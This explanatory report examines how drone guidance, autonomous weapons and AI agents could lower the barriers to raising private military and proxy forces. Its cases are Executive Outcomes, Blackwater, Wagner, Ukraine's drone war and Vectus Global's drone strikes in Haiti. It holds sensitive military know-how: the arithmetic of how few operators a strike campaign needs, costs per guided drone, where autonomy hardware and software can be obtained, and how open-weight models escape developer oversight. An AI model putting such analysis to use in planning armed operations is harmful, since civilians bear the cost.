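# How AI could change the capabilities and accountability of private military and proxy forces

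## Private military companies, mercenaries and proxy forces

Private military companies, mercenaries and proxy militias let governments, and sometimes wealthy private clients, use force without sending their own soldiers. The practice is ancient. *Addressing risks to human rights and the rule of law*, Orlando's 2024 report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, describes how fighters for hire easily found work in Greece after the Peloponnesian wars, Italian city-states paid captains known as condottieri, and the East India Company came to employ more than 250,000 fighting men. Artificial intelligence (AI) has now entered this trade through drones that can steer themselves and software that does some of the work of a headquarters. It could change how much money, time and skill it takes to raise a private force, and how hard it is to hold anyone accountable for what the force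 does.

### Definitions and where they overlap

A private military and security company (PMSC) is a business that sells armed or military services, from guarding and training to combat. The Montreux Document, a non-binding statement of law and good practice that seventeen states finalised in 2008, applies the term regardless of what the business calls itself. In ordinary speech, a mercenary is anyone who fights for pay in a foreign war. The legal meaning is much narrower because the treaties require a person to meet several conditions at once, including ones on nationality and pay.

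A proxy force is an armed group or company that fights or sabotages for a state without being part of its armed forces. Its patron is the state or person that pays, arms or directs it. Patrons often want deniability, the ability to dispute their part in an operation whether or not others believe them. Attribution, which makes deniability harder, can mean either establishing who carried out an act or legally treating the act as a state's own.

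These categories overlap. Executive Outcomes, which fought in Angola in the 1990s, was a South African company. *Angola*, Cleary's study of the firm's part in that war, finds no doubt that many of its men were recruits who fought for money. But some of its rank and file may have been Angolan nationals, whom the treaty definition of a mercenary excludes. Two of the firm's men in the same platoon could therefore have differed in legal status.

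Senior Russian officials also stretch the word "mercenary" to cover the foreigners in Ukraine's International Legion. Orlando's committee regards these foreigners as members of the Ukrainian armed forces, which puts them outside the legal definition of a mercenary.

The Russian Wagner Group was both a business and a proxy. It called itself a private military company and fought for the Russian state, although Russian law prohibits such companies. For that reason, Orlando would distinguish Wagner from true private military and security companies, which register and operate under the law of their home states. Other classifications draw the line differently. The Pro-Government Militias database at the University of Mannheim, for example, lists the commercial contractor Executive Outcomes as a militia. What a force does and who pays for it matter more than its registration when working out what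 it needs in order to exist.

### Executive Outcomes in Angola

Eeben Barlow, a former officer of the South African army's 32 Battalion, founded Executive Outcomes (EO). He staffed it largely with veterans of that battalion, the army's reconnaissance regiments and Koevoet, a paramilitary unit. EO's first battle was for Soyo, an oil town in northern Angola that the rebel movement UNITA had overrun. According to Cleary, 80 to 100 EO men, supported by two Angolan battalions, retook the town in May 1993. UNITA recaptured it once EO left.

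The Angolan government wanted more such help, and in September 1993 it signed a twelve-month, $40 million contract for EO to train 5,000 soldiers and thirty pilots and direct operations at the front. EO sent about 500 men. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, quoting a British intelligence document, reported that the oil company Ranger had provided $30 million for the operation. Many of the recruits had fought on UNITA's side during the 1980s, and they now taught the Angolan army to counter tactics they had once taught UNITA.

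As well as providing training, EO planned campaigns with the Angolan general staff, sent small teams to fight on their own and alongside Angolan special forces, and flew bombing raids on UNITA-held towns. During 1994 the army recovered the Cafunfo diamond fields and the cities of Uíge and Huambo. The company stayed until January 1996, a month after President Clinton had pressed Angola's president to send it away. It formally withdrew 178 men, though its senior officers boasted in private that enough others had stayed behind for essential tasks.

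UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, proposed a ceasefire on 11 August 1993, about a month before EO signed its contract, which weakens EO's claim that its intervention forced him to negotiate. Cleary argues that the company instead prolonged the war, since the government had sent negotiators to several rounds of talks and lost interest in a ceasefire only once it had a prospect of winning. That is plausible but harder to establish, because the UN Security Council freed the government to buy arms in the same month that EO signed. By October 1994 Angola had spent about $2 billion on new equipment, fifty times the price of EO's first contract. Cleary does not suggest that the war would have stopped without the company.

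### Executive Outcomes in Sierra Leone

The war in Sierra Leone was smaller and is a clearer baseline, because the accounts record who supplied what. By early 1995 the rebels of the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) were close to the capital, Freetown. The mines that earned the government its foreign currency had shut, and much of the army lived by looting. The government had already hired one private force, 58 Gurkhas under an American commander, but they left the country after the rebels killed him in an ambush.

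*Fighting for diamonds*, Douglas's chapter on private military companies in Sierra Leone, reports that the mining company Branch Energy introduced EO to the government and negotiated the contract. The price was $2 million a month for 150 to 200 fully equipped soldiers with helicopter support, or between $10,000 and $13,000 per man, aircraft included. The first fifty men landed in May 1995. *Adapt or Die*, Fitzsimmons's study of why the company won, puts the force at about 80 men at the start and 250 at the peak, while the Mannheim database has around 350. The difference may partly come from a secret agreement, which Douglas reports, for 200 extra soldiers during the 1996 elections.

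They faced some 4,000 rebels, of whom perhaps 500 or 600 formed a hard core. EO and government troops broke the siege of Freetown in ten days, then cleared the Kono diamond district within a few more days against little resistance. EO located rebel camps through radio interception, air reconnaissance and local informants, pinned the rebels in place with helicopters and mortars, and then sent in infantry, often by helicopter, to finish the attack. The company had two old armoured vehicles, fewer than ten Land Rovers, two Mi-17 transport helicopters and, when the government allowed it, one Mi-24 gunship.

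Fitzsimmons attributes the results to military culture. EO's junior leaders made their own decisions and its men kept training on unfamiliar weapons, whereas the RUF's leader, Foday Sankoh, sent every order by radio and had people shot for questioning them. Much of the evidence is testimony from EO's own veterans, who had reason to credit their skill over their helicopters. The RUF was also a weak opponent, made up largely of kidnapped conscripts who, according to one EO commander, mostly closed their eyes when they fired. About 200 skilled men with aircraft and local allies beat 4,000 very bad soldiers, but that ratio can't be generalized to other conflicts.

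The government struggled to pay EO from the start. It had no cash, so it pledged half of the tax revenue from a titanium mine, Sierra Rutile, which then failed to reopen. Between May and November 1995 it paid nothing, and EO covered the costs from its Angolan business. In December the company threatened to leave unless it got a payment plan, and the two sides agreed on a remaining debt of $13.5 million. Ahmad Tejan Kabbah, the elected president who took office in 1996, negotiated the monthly fee down to $1.2 million, and his government later cut the payments to $900,000 and then $700,000. EO calculated that it received $15.7 million of the $35.3 million it was due.

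A peace agreement ended the contract. Sankoh had lost several bases and more than 500 of his most experienced fighters in a few weeks, but when he signed the Abidjan accord on 30 November 1996 he had secured the term that mattered most to him, which required EO to leave within five weeks. Douglas rejects the common claim that the International Monetary Fund ordered the company out, citing sources close to the Fund who said that it had pressed Kabbah to cut the deficit without saying how. The unpaid bills and foreign distaste for mercenaries gave the president further reasons to end the contract. The Mail & Guardian added that the company had little left to do, having beaten the rebels into an accord. EO left in January 1997 according to Douglas, or in February according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Detailed Implementation Timeline*. Soldiers overthrew Kabbah in May.

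### Blackwater and the contractors in Iraq

The US government had the money to pay its contractors in Iraq. Two former US Navy SEALs founded Blackwater in 1997, and by 2007 it had received more than $1 billion in government contracts. It became notorious that year when its guards killed civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad, but it was one firm in a large market. In August 2008 the Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for the US Congress, counted about 190,000 contractors in Iraq and nearby countries, roughly one for every American soldier.

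Most of the contractors cooked, built, drove or interpreted. Between 25,000 and 30,000 people worked in private security, and an industry estimate of 30,000 included 15,000 Iraqis and only about 5,000 Americans. Firms needed private guards because the US military protected contractors only if they deployed with combat forces or directly supported its mission. A firm rebuilding a power station, for example, had to hire its own. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that spending on private security totaled $6 billion to $10 billion from 2003 to 2007.

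Blackwater billed $1,222 a day for each guard, according to the Congressional Budget Office. That rate also covered overheads and profit, but it is widely repeated as what the guards earned, which would be several times a sergeant's pay. When the office compared a security contract with a military unit doing similar work, the costs did not differ greatly. On this evidence, private forces attract governments less because their fighters are cheap than because a government can save money by letting a contract lapse in peacetime, whereas it must go on paying for a military unit.

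### Wagner and Africa Corps

Wagner's fighters first appeared in 2014, during Russia's seizure of Crimea, and then fought in eastern Ukraine. The group later operated in Syria, Libya, the Central African Republic, Mali and Sudan. It earned its own money abroad but relied on the Russian state in ways that no ordinary company could. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it fought in co-ordination with the regular army and filled its ranks with convicts whom the state had pardoned. Orlando lists deniability and help in evading economic sanctions among Wagner's main uses to Moscow.

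That arrangement broke down after Wagner's mutiny in June 2023. Russia then moved much of the African work to Africa Corps, a force under its defence ministry. Accounts differ on how much changed apart from the name. Orlando cites reports that Wagner was restructured and renamed in Africa, whereas the UK Government's September statement *UN Human Rights Council 57* (2024) describes new groups, including Africa Corps and PMC BEAR, taking Wagner's place. In either case, Russia could still send armed men to Africa.

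### What a private force needs

All three organisations needed the same six things: fighters, weapons, staff work (the planning, intelligence, communications and supply that a headquarters does), money, transport, and a government that would permit or at least tolerate them. They differed in who provided each one. The US government gave Blackwater contracts and legal permission. The Russian government gave Wagner pardoned prisoners and overlooked its own ban. In Sierra Leone, the six were provided as follows.

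| Input | What EO brought or bought | What the client and its allies supplied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 150–200 veterans under the first contract | Army companies that EO trained; 2,000–3,000 Kamajors, a militia of traditional hunters | Douglas |
| Weapons | Arms bought for cash, mostly through Russian middlemen | The Mi-24 gunship; air support from Nigerian jets | Venter, Douglas |
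| Staff work | Planning, intelligence, communications and training courses | A joint headquarters in Freetown; Kamajor scouts | Douglas |
| Money | Credit from its Angolan business | $15.7 million of the $35.3 million due | Douglas |
| Transport | Mi-17 helicopters, two Boeing 727s, an aircraft for the wounded | A base at the army's headquarters | Venter |
| Permission | A policy of working only for recognised governments | The contract, and diplomatic help abroad | Venter, Douglas |

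Much of the equipment was cheap. The war correspondent Venter reported in *Flight International* that EO paid $560,000 for each of its Boeing 727s, and that its executives found no restrictions on arms sales in a market glutted with Soviet stock. EO could also hire ground crews, mainly Belarusians. But it had so much trouble with the weapons they fitted, perhaps partly because of tampering, that it tended to use simpler machine guns instead.

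In economics, a barrier to entry is whatever keeps a newcomer out of a market. For a private force, it is the money, time, skill and permission needed to assemble the six inputs. EO's men arrived within weeks of a contract because the South African state had already done the hardest part by spending years training them. Even so, its experienced pilots took several weeks to learn the Mi-24. A client without access to such veterans could have bought the same helicopters and got very little use from them.

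A private force could lose the permission it needed from governments at any point. When EO's crews flew their Mi-17s across Africa to Sierra Leone, the Nigerian military arrested them, threatened to execute them, and released them only after Sierra Leone's foreign minister intervened. Later, American pressure forced EO out of one country and a peace accord forced it out of the other, though no enemy had beaten it. A technology that makes fighters or weapons cheaper would not reduce this dependence on permission unless it also made the force easier to hide.

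### The AI terms

Private forces already use some of this technology. In *The Business of Security*, a 2025 introduction to a series of articles on regulating private military and security companies (PMSCs), Citroni, Gabriele and colleagues list drone warfare, AI-enhanced surveillance and cyber operations among the companies' current activities. These activities need to be considered separately, because much drone warfare involves no AI.

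Under remote control, a person steers the machine and decides what it attacks. A common example is the FPV (first-person-view) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies using a live video feed, often carrying an explosive. It gives a small group a cheap guided weapon and keeps the pilot out of rifle range, but each drone in the air needs a trained pilot and a working radio link. Autonomy means that software takes over some of the pilot's tasks, and it comes in degrees.

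With terminal guidance, a modest form of autonomy, a person picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, so the attack can succeed even if jamming cuts the link to the operator. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A swarm is a group of drones that use software to share data and coordinate their actions. Swarming does not require autonomy in choosing targets, since the drones can spread themselves over an area while a person still approves every strike.

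Computers have long helped people aim weapons. Carl Alberts, who flew the Mi-24 for EO, told Venter that he only had to keep the sight on the target while the firing system corrected for the helicopter's movement. He still had to fly there and choose what to shoot. The question about newer systems is how many of those jobs they take over.

Other kinds of AI can help with staff work. A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets, routes or plans to a person, who can accept or reject them. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using other software. For example, it might search shipping records, compare suppliers and draft the orders, whereas a decision-support system would only make a recommendation.

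Many AI developers run their models on their own computers and can refuse a customer or cut one off, which gives them a small share of the power governments had to permit EO's work. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so a private force that has a copy and the hardware to run it needs no further permission from the developer.

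## Autonomous drones and the number of people a strike needs

Executive Outcomes (EO) found it easier to buy helicopters than to fly them. FPV drones are far cheaper, but under ordinary remote control each one in the air still needs its own pilot. Guidance software is meant to remove that need. So far it can do much of the pilot's work in some parts of a strike, but very little in others.

### The steps of a strike

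An FPV strike has five steps: finding a target, choosing to attack it, flying to it, hitting it and assessing the damage. A reconnaissance drone usually finds the target, since it can stay in the air longer. A commander or crew member decides what to attack. The pilot then flies the FPV drone there using its video feed and steers it into the target. The explosion ends the feed, so another drone has to assess the damage.

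Automatic target recognition software now helps find targets by picking out vehicles or people in the camera picture, and it lets the drone lock on to them. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. The software constantly needs new footage because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. Someone also has to get a camera over the right area before the software can pick out a target.

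In most strikes, a person still decides whether to attack. CSIS found that people were still making these decisions in Ukraine. A year later, KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) still described AI there as mainly "human-in-the-loop", meaning that a person must approve what the software proposes.

Flying takes the most practice, and jamming can disrupt it at any moment. Terminal guidance takes over only at the end. The pilot has to bring the drone close enough for the software to begin its attack, and if the radio link fails before then, the mission may fail too, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*. More advanced software also navigates the route by comparing the ground below with stored images, a technique that now runs on small, inexpensive chips. Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version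 of it in the 1980s, according to a November 2026 investigation of Russia's long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN.

Assessing a strike also requires cameras. Ukrainian forces recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025 (DroneXL, 2026), and somebody had to obtain the footage of each one. Software can help sort the footage.

Guidance software does not do the jobs around these steps. People charge batteries, attach explosives, carry the drones forward, launch them and repair any that come back. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS notes that people operated these machines by remote control. The attack kept soldiers out of the line of fire, but it did not show that fewer soldiers were needed.

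### Hit rates, training and prices

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, which in this study includes the final approach, raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Crews that had needed eight or nine drones per target could often manage with one or two, which is consistent with those rates. But the study relies on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the software. According to the study, Ukrainian forces expect a strike to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point.

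Other accounts start from a higher baseline. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50 percent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. From that baseline, a rate of 70 to 80 percent would be an improvement of roughly one and a half to two and a half times, compared with CSIS's figure of three to four times.

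Jamming probably explains much of the low hit rate under manual control. Euromaidan Press (2025), retelling a Forbes article, reported that jamming brought down at least half of FPV drones before they reached the target. If so, even a perfect pilot could not have hit more than half the time. Autonomous guidance can keep a jammed drone on course only if the drone loses its link near the target.

The same article quoted developers who claimed an 80 percent hit rate, supposedly higher than human pilots achieve. "Michael", the commander of a Ukrainian National Guard drone unit called Typhoon, disputed this. His unit had tested the software a couple of times with inconclusive results, because the target had to stand out clearly from its background.

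That was in March 2025, and the technology has spread a great deal since. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that short-range FPV drones began to get AI guidance on a large scale in 2025. In spring 2026, fixed-wing drones with the same kind of guidance began to hit Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Axe considers the jamming problem largely solved. Such wide adoption suggests that the units find guidance useful, but it doesn't show how often the drones hit their targets.

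Autonomous functions also shorten training. According to CSIS, learning to fly a drone with these functions takes between 30 minutes and a day, while manual flying required extensive practice. A new operator would presumably still have to learn how to handle explosives and hide a launch site. Even so, the shorter training may matter more to a private force than the hit rate, because a force that can teach a recruit to fly an attack drone in a day has less need of veterans like EO's.

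Auterion, a drone-software company based in Virginia and Munich, has supplied Ukraine under several contracts with known prices. Auterion (2025) announced a $50 million Pentagon contract for 33,000 "strike kits", or about $1,500 each. A kit lets a manually flown drone follow a moving target from up to a kilometre away. Auterion (2026) announced that in July 2026 the company and its Ukrainian partner Skyfall began delivering 50,000 Shrike FPV drones with terminal guidance already installed. Auterion's chief executive valued that contract at about €90 million, according to Azatutyun, Radio Free Europe's Armenian service. That comes to about €1,800 for a complete guided drone.

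Longer-range drones cost much more. Auterion and another Ukrainian partner are building more than 5,000 long-range attack drones near Munich for about €300 million, the German aviation site aero.de reported in *Deutsche Serienproduktion von Drohnen für Kiew geht los* (2026). That works out to nearly €60,000 per drone.

These orders are large for one supplier, but the 50,000 Shrikes amount to only about 1 percent of Ukrainian companies' annual output of FPV drones, which the Australian Army Research Centre put at 4.5 million by 2025. The total share of drones with guidance is higher because Auterion has competitors.

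### One hundred hits a day

Suppose a force wants 100 hits a day and each pilot can make ten flights a day. These figures, and the swarm of five drones in the last row, are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. The number of drones needed each day is 100 divided by the hit rate, and the number of pilots is that result divided by how many drones each pilot can fly in a day.

| Method | Hit rate | Drones per operator at a time | Drones used per day | Pilots or operators |
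|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 20% | 1 | 500 | 50 |
| Terminal guidance | 70% | 1 | 143 | 15 |
| Guidance and swarm software | 70% | 5 | 143 | 3 |

Guidance reduces the number of both drones and pilots needed, because fewer attacks fail. Swarm software reduces only the number of pilots, since each hit still uses the same number of drones and people still have to prepare them. If one person can prepare and launch 20 drones a day (another assumption), the manual force needs 25 people for this work, and either of the guided forces needs eight. The total, including pilots, then falls from 75 people to 23 with guidance and to 11 with guidance and swarm software, and eight of those 11 prepare and launch drones. A force equipped like this would run short of munitions, launch crews or mechanics long before pilots.

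The munitions are also expensive. At 143 a day, the delivery of 50,000 Shrikes would last just under a year. At €1,800 each, the drones would cost about €7.7 million a month, well above the $2 million EO charged for its entire force in Sierra Leone, even allowing for inflation.

Guidance does not always make a hit cheaper. CSIS describes a marked fall in the cost of strikes, but the saving depends on the price of the drone and how often manual pilots miss. If manual pilots hit 20 percent of the time, a $1,500 guidance kit saves enough drones to cover its price only when the plain drone costs more than $600. If they hit 40 percent of the time, the middle of the official's range, the plain drone has to cost more than $2,000. Below those prices, the buyer pays extra to need fewer pilots and less training, which could still be worthwhile for a force that struggles to recruit.

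The example is small by Ukrainian standards but very large for a private force. Ukraine's confirmed strikes averaged more than 2,200 a day in 2025, and Fried's *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* cites an estimate of 10,000 drones used daily. For ten hits a day, a private force would need five pilots with manual control, two with guidance or one with a swarm. The guided drones would cost roughly €800,000 a month. Saving three or four pilots would hardly change what such a force can do, so at this scale the main benefits are shorter training and resistance to jamming.

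The swarm in the last row also goes beyond what companies have shown in public tests with live warheads. In January 2026, on a military range in Florida, a single operator used Auterion's software to direct three drones against three targets. According to Auterion (2026), the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, and the software handled navigation, formation and the final approach. If each operator directed three drones at a time, the example would need five operators instead of three. Auterion has also linked ten drones from different manufacturers in one demonstration, but several people guided them. The Shrikes now going to Ukraine do not have this ability yet, though the company promises it in a later software update.

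In June 2025 Ukraine's security service used 117 quadcopters to hit 41 aircraft at four Russian airfields, according to Science at Risk's *The FPV war* (2026). Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) notes that each drone reportedly had its own pilot. If each operator had controlled five drones, 24 people could have flown them all, but it would have been harder to say who was responsible for each hit. Somebody would still have had to smuggle the drones close to the airfields in wooden containers.

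### Drones that pick their own targets

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian experts believe that nobody was flying it, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Meduza (2026). The drones that struck the city carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and this one was in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Its computer, a small civilian module called the Nvidia Jetson Orin, held unencrypted data. The experts found stored images of the terrain, and code that showed which kinds of object the software could recognise and attack.

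A person had still chosen the petrol station, but according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the software selected the final target during the last stretch of the flight. It had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

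The drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon because its software picked the object to attack without further human action. But a person had set the site in advance, so "fully autonomous", as many headlines described it, is a slight overstatement. The drones also do not appear to have been a swarm in the strict sense, because without radio signals they had no obvious way to share data.

The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are not neutral, though parts of it have outside support. Times reporters photographed the modules in two other wrecked drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were its product. The article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine is running its own tests in occupied Crimea. In September the UN human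 rights chief, Volker Türk, backed calls for an urgent ban on such weapons, Farge reported for Reuters.

A drone like this needs no pilot once it is in the air. Someone loads the route, the images and the types of target beforehand, and one person could prepare many drones in turn. Its hit rate is unknown. If it hit only 20 percent of the time, the force in the example would again need 500 drones a day. It would no longer need pilots, but keeping it supplied with drones would be much harder.

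The hardware is fairly easy to get. A Jetson Orin costs several hundred dollars, and Nvidia told the Times that it does not sell the modules in Russia but cannot track what resellers do with them. A private force could presumably buy from the same resellers.

Software is harder to obtain, though less so than it used to be. Ukrainian engineers build on open-source computer vision programs and train small models on small sets of images, some of them from social media, according to CSIS. They also encrypt the software, because an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks. A private force that wanted its own version would need a steady supply of footage from where it fights and a few capable engineers, who would be harder to replace than its pilots.

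### Drones and drone skills beyond state armies

In an earlier episode, in 2020, forces in Libya used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it dives into a target). Nobody has established that its autonomous mode was switched on, although the episode is often cited as the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) describes the Kargu-2 as one of the foremost systems able to identify and attack particular people without an operator. Governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether anyone has used such autonomous modes in the field.

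A drone with both modes looks the same from the ground whether or not a person is guiding it. Witnesses could say that a Kargu-2 attacked them, but not whether a person or the drone itself had selected them as targets. In Zaporizhzhia, the missing antennas and readable computer gave investigators much more evidence.

Mexican drug cartels made drones part of their fighting without autonomy. They carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first six months of 2023, according to CSIS figures cited in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026). The pace in 2023 was more than twice that of 2022. This growth came before AI guidance spread among Ukrainian drone units in 2025, so it is evidence of what an armed group with money can do with cheap remote-controlled drones.

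People may carry these skills from one war to another. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that cartel-linked operatives had infiltrated Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones, an allegation that Ukrainian counter-intelligence was investigating in July 2025. Any such training did not start the trend, since the cartels' drone attacks had passed 100 a year before the Legion existed. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, rather than knowledge of AI, has spread in this way so far.

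Foreigners can learn to fly FPV drones in combat in Ukraine. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, recounts six months as an international volunteer on an FPV team in the Donbas. He was disillusioned by how easily the drones could be jammed, but such experience would be valuable to any group with no drone experience of its own.

India's National Investigation Agency is examining whether an American mercenary gave Indian insurgents drone training, according to a November 2026 report by the news service ETV Bharat, which Isenberg (2026) republished in *NIA Probes Whether Indian Insurgents Received Drone Training From US Mercenary*. The inquiry may not confirm the allegations.

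If guidance software keeps improving, veterans may matter less to the spread of drone capabilities and suppliers may matter more. A group that can train a pilot in a day has little reason to send people to a foreign war, but it still has to get the software from somewhere. That software is easier to control than the skills of returning fighters, which no government can take back, because a supplier can encrypt it or refuse to sell it.

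### Small forces against states

After the Florida test, Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said, "This is how smaller forces defeat larger ones." The company added in its announcement that a small unit with such drones could stop armoured formations, a task that once required air support or artillery. Auterion sells the system, and a test of three drones on a range is weak evidence for a claim about wars. But the claim has some merit, because jamming has been one of the main defences against cheap drones and terminal guidance makes it less effective.

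But the same guidance also helps defenders. RBC-Ukraine's *Unprecedented boost* reports that the 33,000 Auterion kits were primarily for interceptor drones, which chase and destroy the Shahed attack drones that Russia sends against Ukraine. (Auterion's announcement does not mention interceptors.) Airbus (2026) is developing a reusable interceptor, Bird of Prey, that is meant to destroy several attack drones on each flight while connected to NATO's air defence system. A private force might be able to afford a few interceptors, but it is much less likely to have the wider system of sensors and command posts needed to direct them.

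States also have far more drones to lose. Russia launched about 2,800 jet-powered drones at Ukraine in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August*. That is more than half the number of long-range drones in the entire German order, which will take until the middle of 2027 to complete. If both sides have guidance and good interceptors, both will lose many drones, and the side with more factories has the advantage.

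Drones have also worked best as part of a larger force. In RUSI's podcast discussion *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine*, an analyst attributes part of Ukraine's recent improvement to better use of drones, but most of it to combining them properly with infantry, artillery and other tools. EO likewise used a mix of tools in Sierra Leone, and a private force that bought only drones would lack most of them.

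Autonomy might reduce the demand for private forces. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that a state that sends machines instead of soldiers suffers fewer casualties, and so faces less political opposition to going to war. Governments have sometimes hired private companies for much the same reason. A government with enough drones of its own could do the work itself, unless it also wanted deniability.

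Few of these obstacles apply when the opponent is a criminal gang or a badly equipped militia. A handful of pilots with guided drones might have done some of the work of EO's helicopters against the poorly trained rebels in Sierra Leone. Private forces can still find clients who face such enemies. Vectus Global, a private company that has carried out drone strikes in Haiti, has formed a partnership with Swarmer, which makes swarm software.

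## Vectus Global: drone strikes in Haiti and air defence for sale

Haiti is the clearest current case of a private company using cheap drones against badly equipped opponents. Since 1 March 2025, foreign contractors and Haitian police have attacked gangs in and around the capital, Port-au-Prince, with small drones carrying explosives. The contractors work for Vectus Global, headed by Blackwater co-founder Erik Prince. The partnership with Swarmer belongs to a separate Prince company, Vectus Air Defense Systems, which sells protection against drones.

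### The task force and its contract

Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé created the Task Force, the unit that carries out the strikes. It works outside normal police oversight, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* (2026). The government has not told international bodies what the unit's mandate is or who belongs to it, as JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* notes. A source told the Italian newspaper Il Post that the foreigners spend most of their days in a hotel in central Port-au-Prince that no longer takes guests.

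Accounts of the contract's length differ. In August 2025 Coto (2025) reported for the Associated Press that Vectus had a one-year deal and would soon send nearly 200 people from various countries. At about the same time, Prince said the company planned to stay for at least ten years, according to International Intrigue's *What is Erik Prince doing in Haiti?* These reports could both be right if the company signed for one year but hoped to stay longer. Vectus was still fighting in October 2026, after a one-year deal would have expired whether it began in March or August 2025, so the government presumably extended or replaced it.

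The size of the force is also uncertain. *Haiti's Vectus Gamble*, an article on the website of a University of Miami law review, says that about 200 Salvadoran contractors had been in Haiti since March 2025, training police to attack gangs with armed off-the-shelf drones. Hundreds more people from the United States, Europe and El Salvador were supposed to follow. But in December 2026 Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* again put the number at nearly 200, close to the size of the force Executive Outcomes (EO) had in Sierra Leone.

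Prince also hoped to take on customs, transport and revenue collection, according to a person close to him cited in The Irish Times' *A desperate Haiti turns to Erik Prince, Trump ally* (2025). International Intrigue reported a plan to help set up a tax system that would fund Haiti's institutions and presumably Vectus's fees. A company that helped collect taxes would be much better placed to get paid than EO, which had to wait for money from a bankrupt government. It is unclear whether Vectus has begun any of this work. Brian Concannon, who directs the Institute for Justice & Democracy in Haiti, told Responsible Statecraft that Prince's companies seemed poorly suited to rebuilding accountable institutions, given their record.

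The US ambassador to Haiti confirmed that the State Department had licensed Vectus to export defence services there. But in July 2026 a State Department official told Reuters that the US government had no oversight of the company's operations, and that Americans working for it did not have to disclose their activities because their client was a foreign government.

### Counting the dead

The most widely cited figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Haiti: Drone Strikes Put Residents at Risk*, published in March 2026 and quoted at length in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). Between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, drone strikes in 141 operations killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who, according to the reports, were not gang members.

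Human Rights Watch (2026) based its analysis on attacks reported by organisations working in Haiti. It also used information from doctors, victims' relatives and community leaders, as well as videos of strikes, according to Reuters (2026). The UN human rights office also counted 60 civilians dead and 49 injured, although its period ended six days before Human Rights Watch's and its count included helicopter fire. The two organisations therefore probably relied on much of the same data, which makes their matching figures weaker confirmation than two independent counts would be.

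The pace rose sharply. IntelliNews, reporting the same findings, gives 29 attacks from August to October 2025 and 57 from November to late January. In the last quarter of 2025 the company also began to strike new areas, including Cabaret and Pétion-Ville, according to BINUH's *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026). (BINUH is the UN's political office in the country.)

One of the worst strikes came on 20 September 2025, when a drone exploded outside a recreational complex in Port-au-Prince where a gang leader was giving presents to children. Human Rights Watch found that it killed nine children and one other person who did not belong to a gang, Common Dreams reports. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, dated the strike to 23 September and counted 15 dead civilians, eight of them children. Totals for the whole campaign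 must be rough, since researchers disagree on the toll of even such a notorious attack.

From October to December 2025, drones and helicopters killed or injured about 590 people. BINUH identified 32 of them, or 5 percent, as residents with no tie to gangs, compared with 19 percent of casualties in police ground operations. The figures for air attacks come from subtracting the casualties of ground operations from BINUH's totals.

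That comparison depends on who counts as a gang member. Investigators can seldom visit strike sites in gang territory, and BINUH says its limited field capacity keeps it from establishing the ages of many young victims. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimates that 30 to 50 percent of Haitian gang members are minors. The strikes may therefore have killed many more than 17 children, including some whom the gangs had forced to join. Relatives and gang members told Il Post that the strikes had killed hundreds of civilians. The gangs have an interest in saying so, but the relatives' accounts are harder to dismiss.

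The latest figures are lower. BINUH counted 69 residents killed or injured by drones from January to March 2026, including five children. For April to June, BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) lists nine, including six children. Il Post reports that the strikes have slowed because the gangs have left some central districts that used to be frequent targets.

### Human pilots and little need for AI

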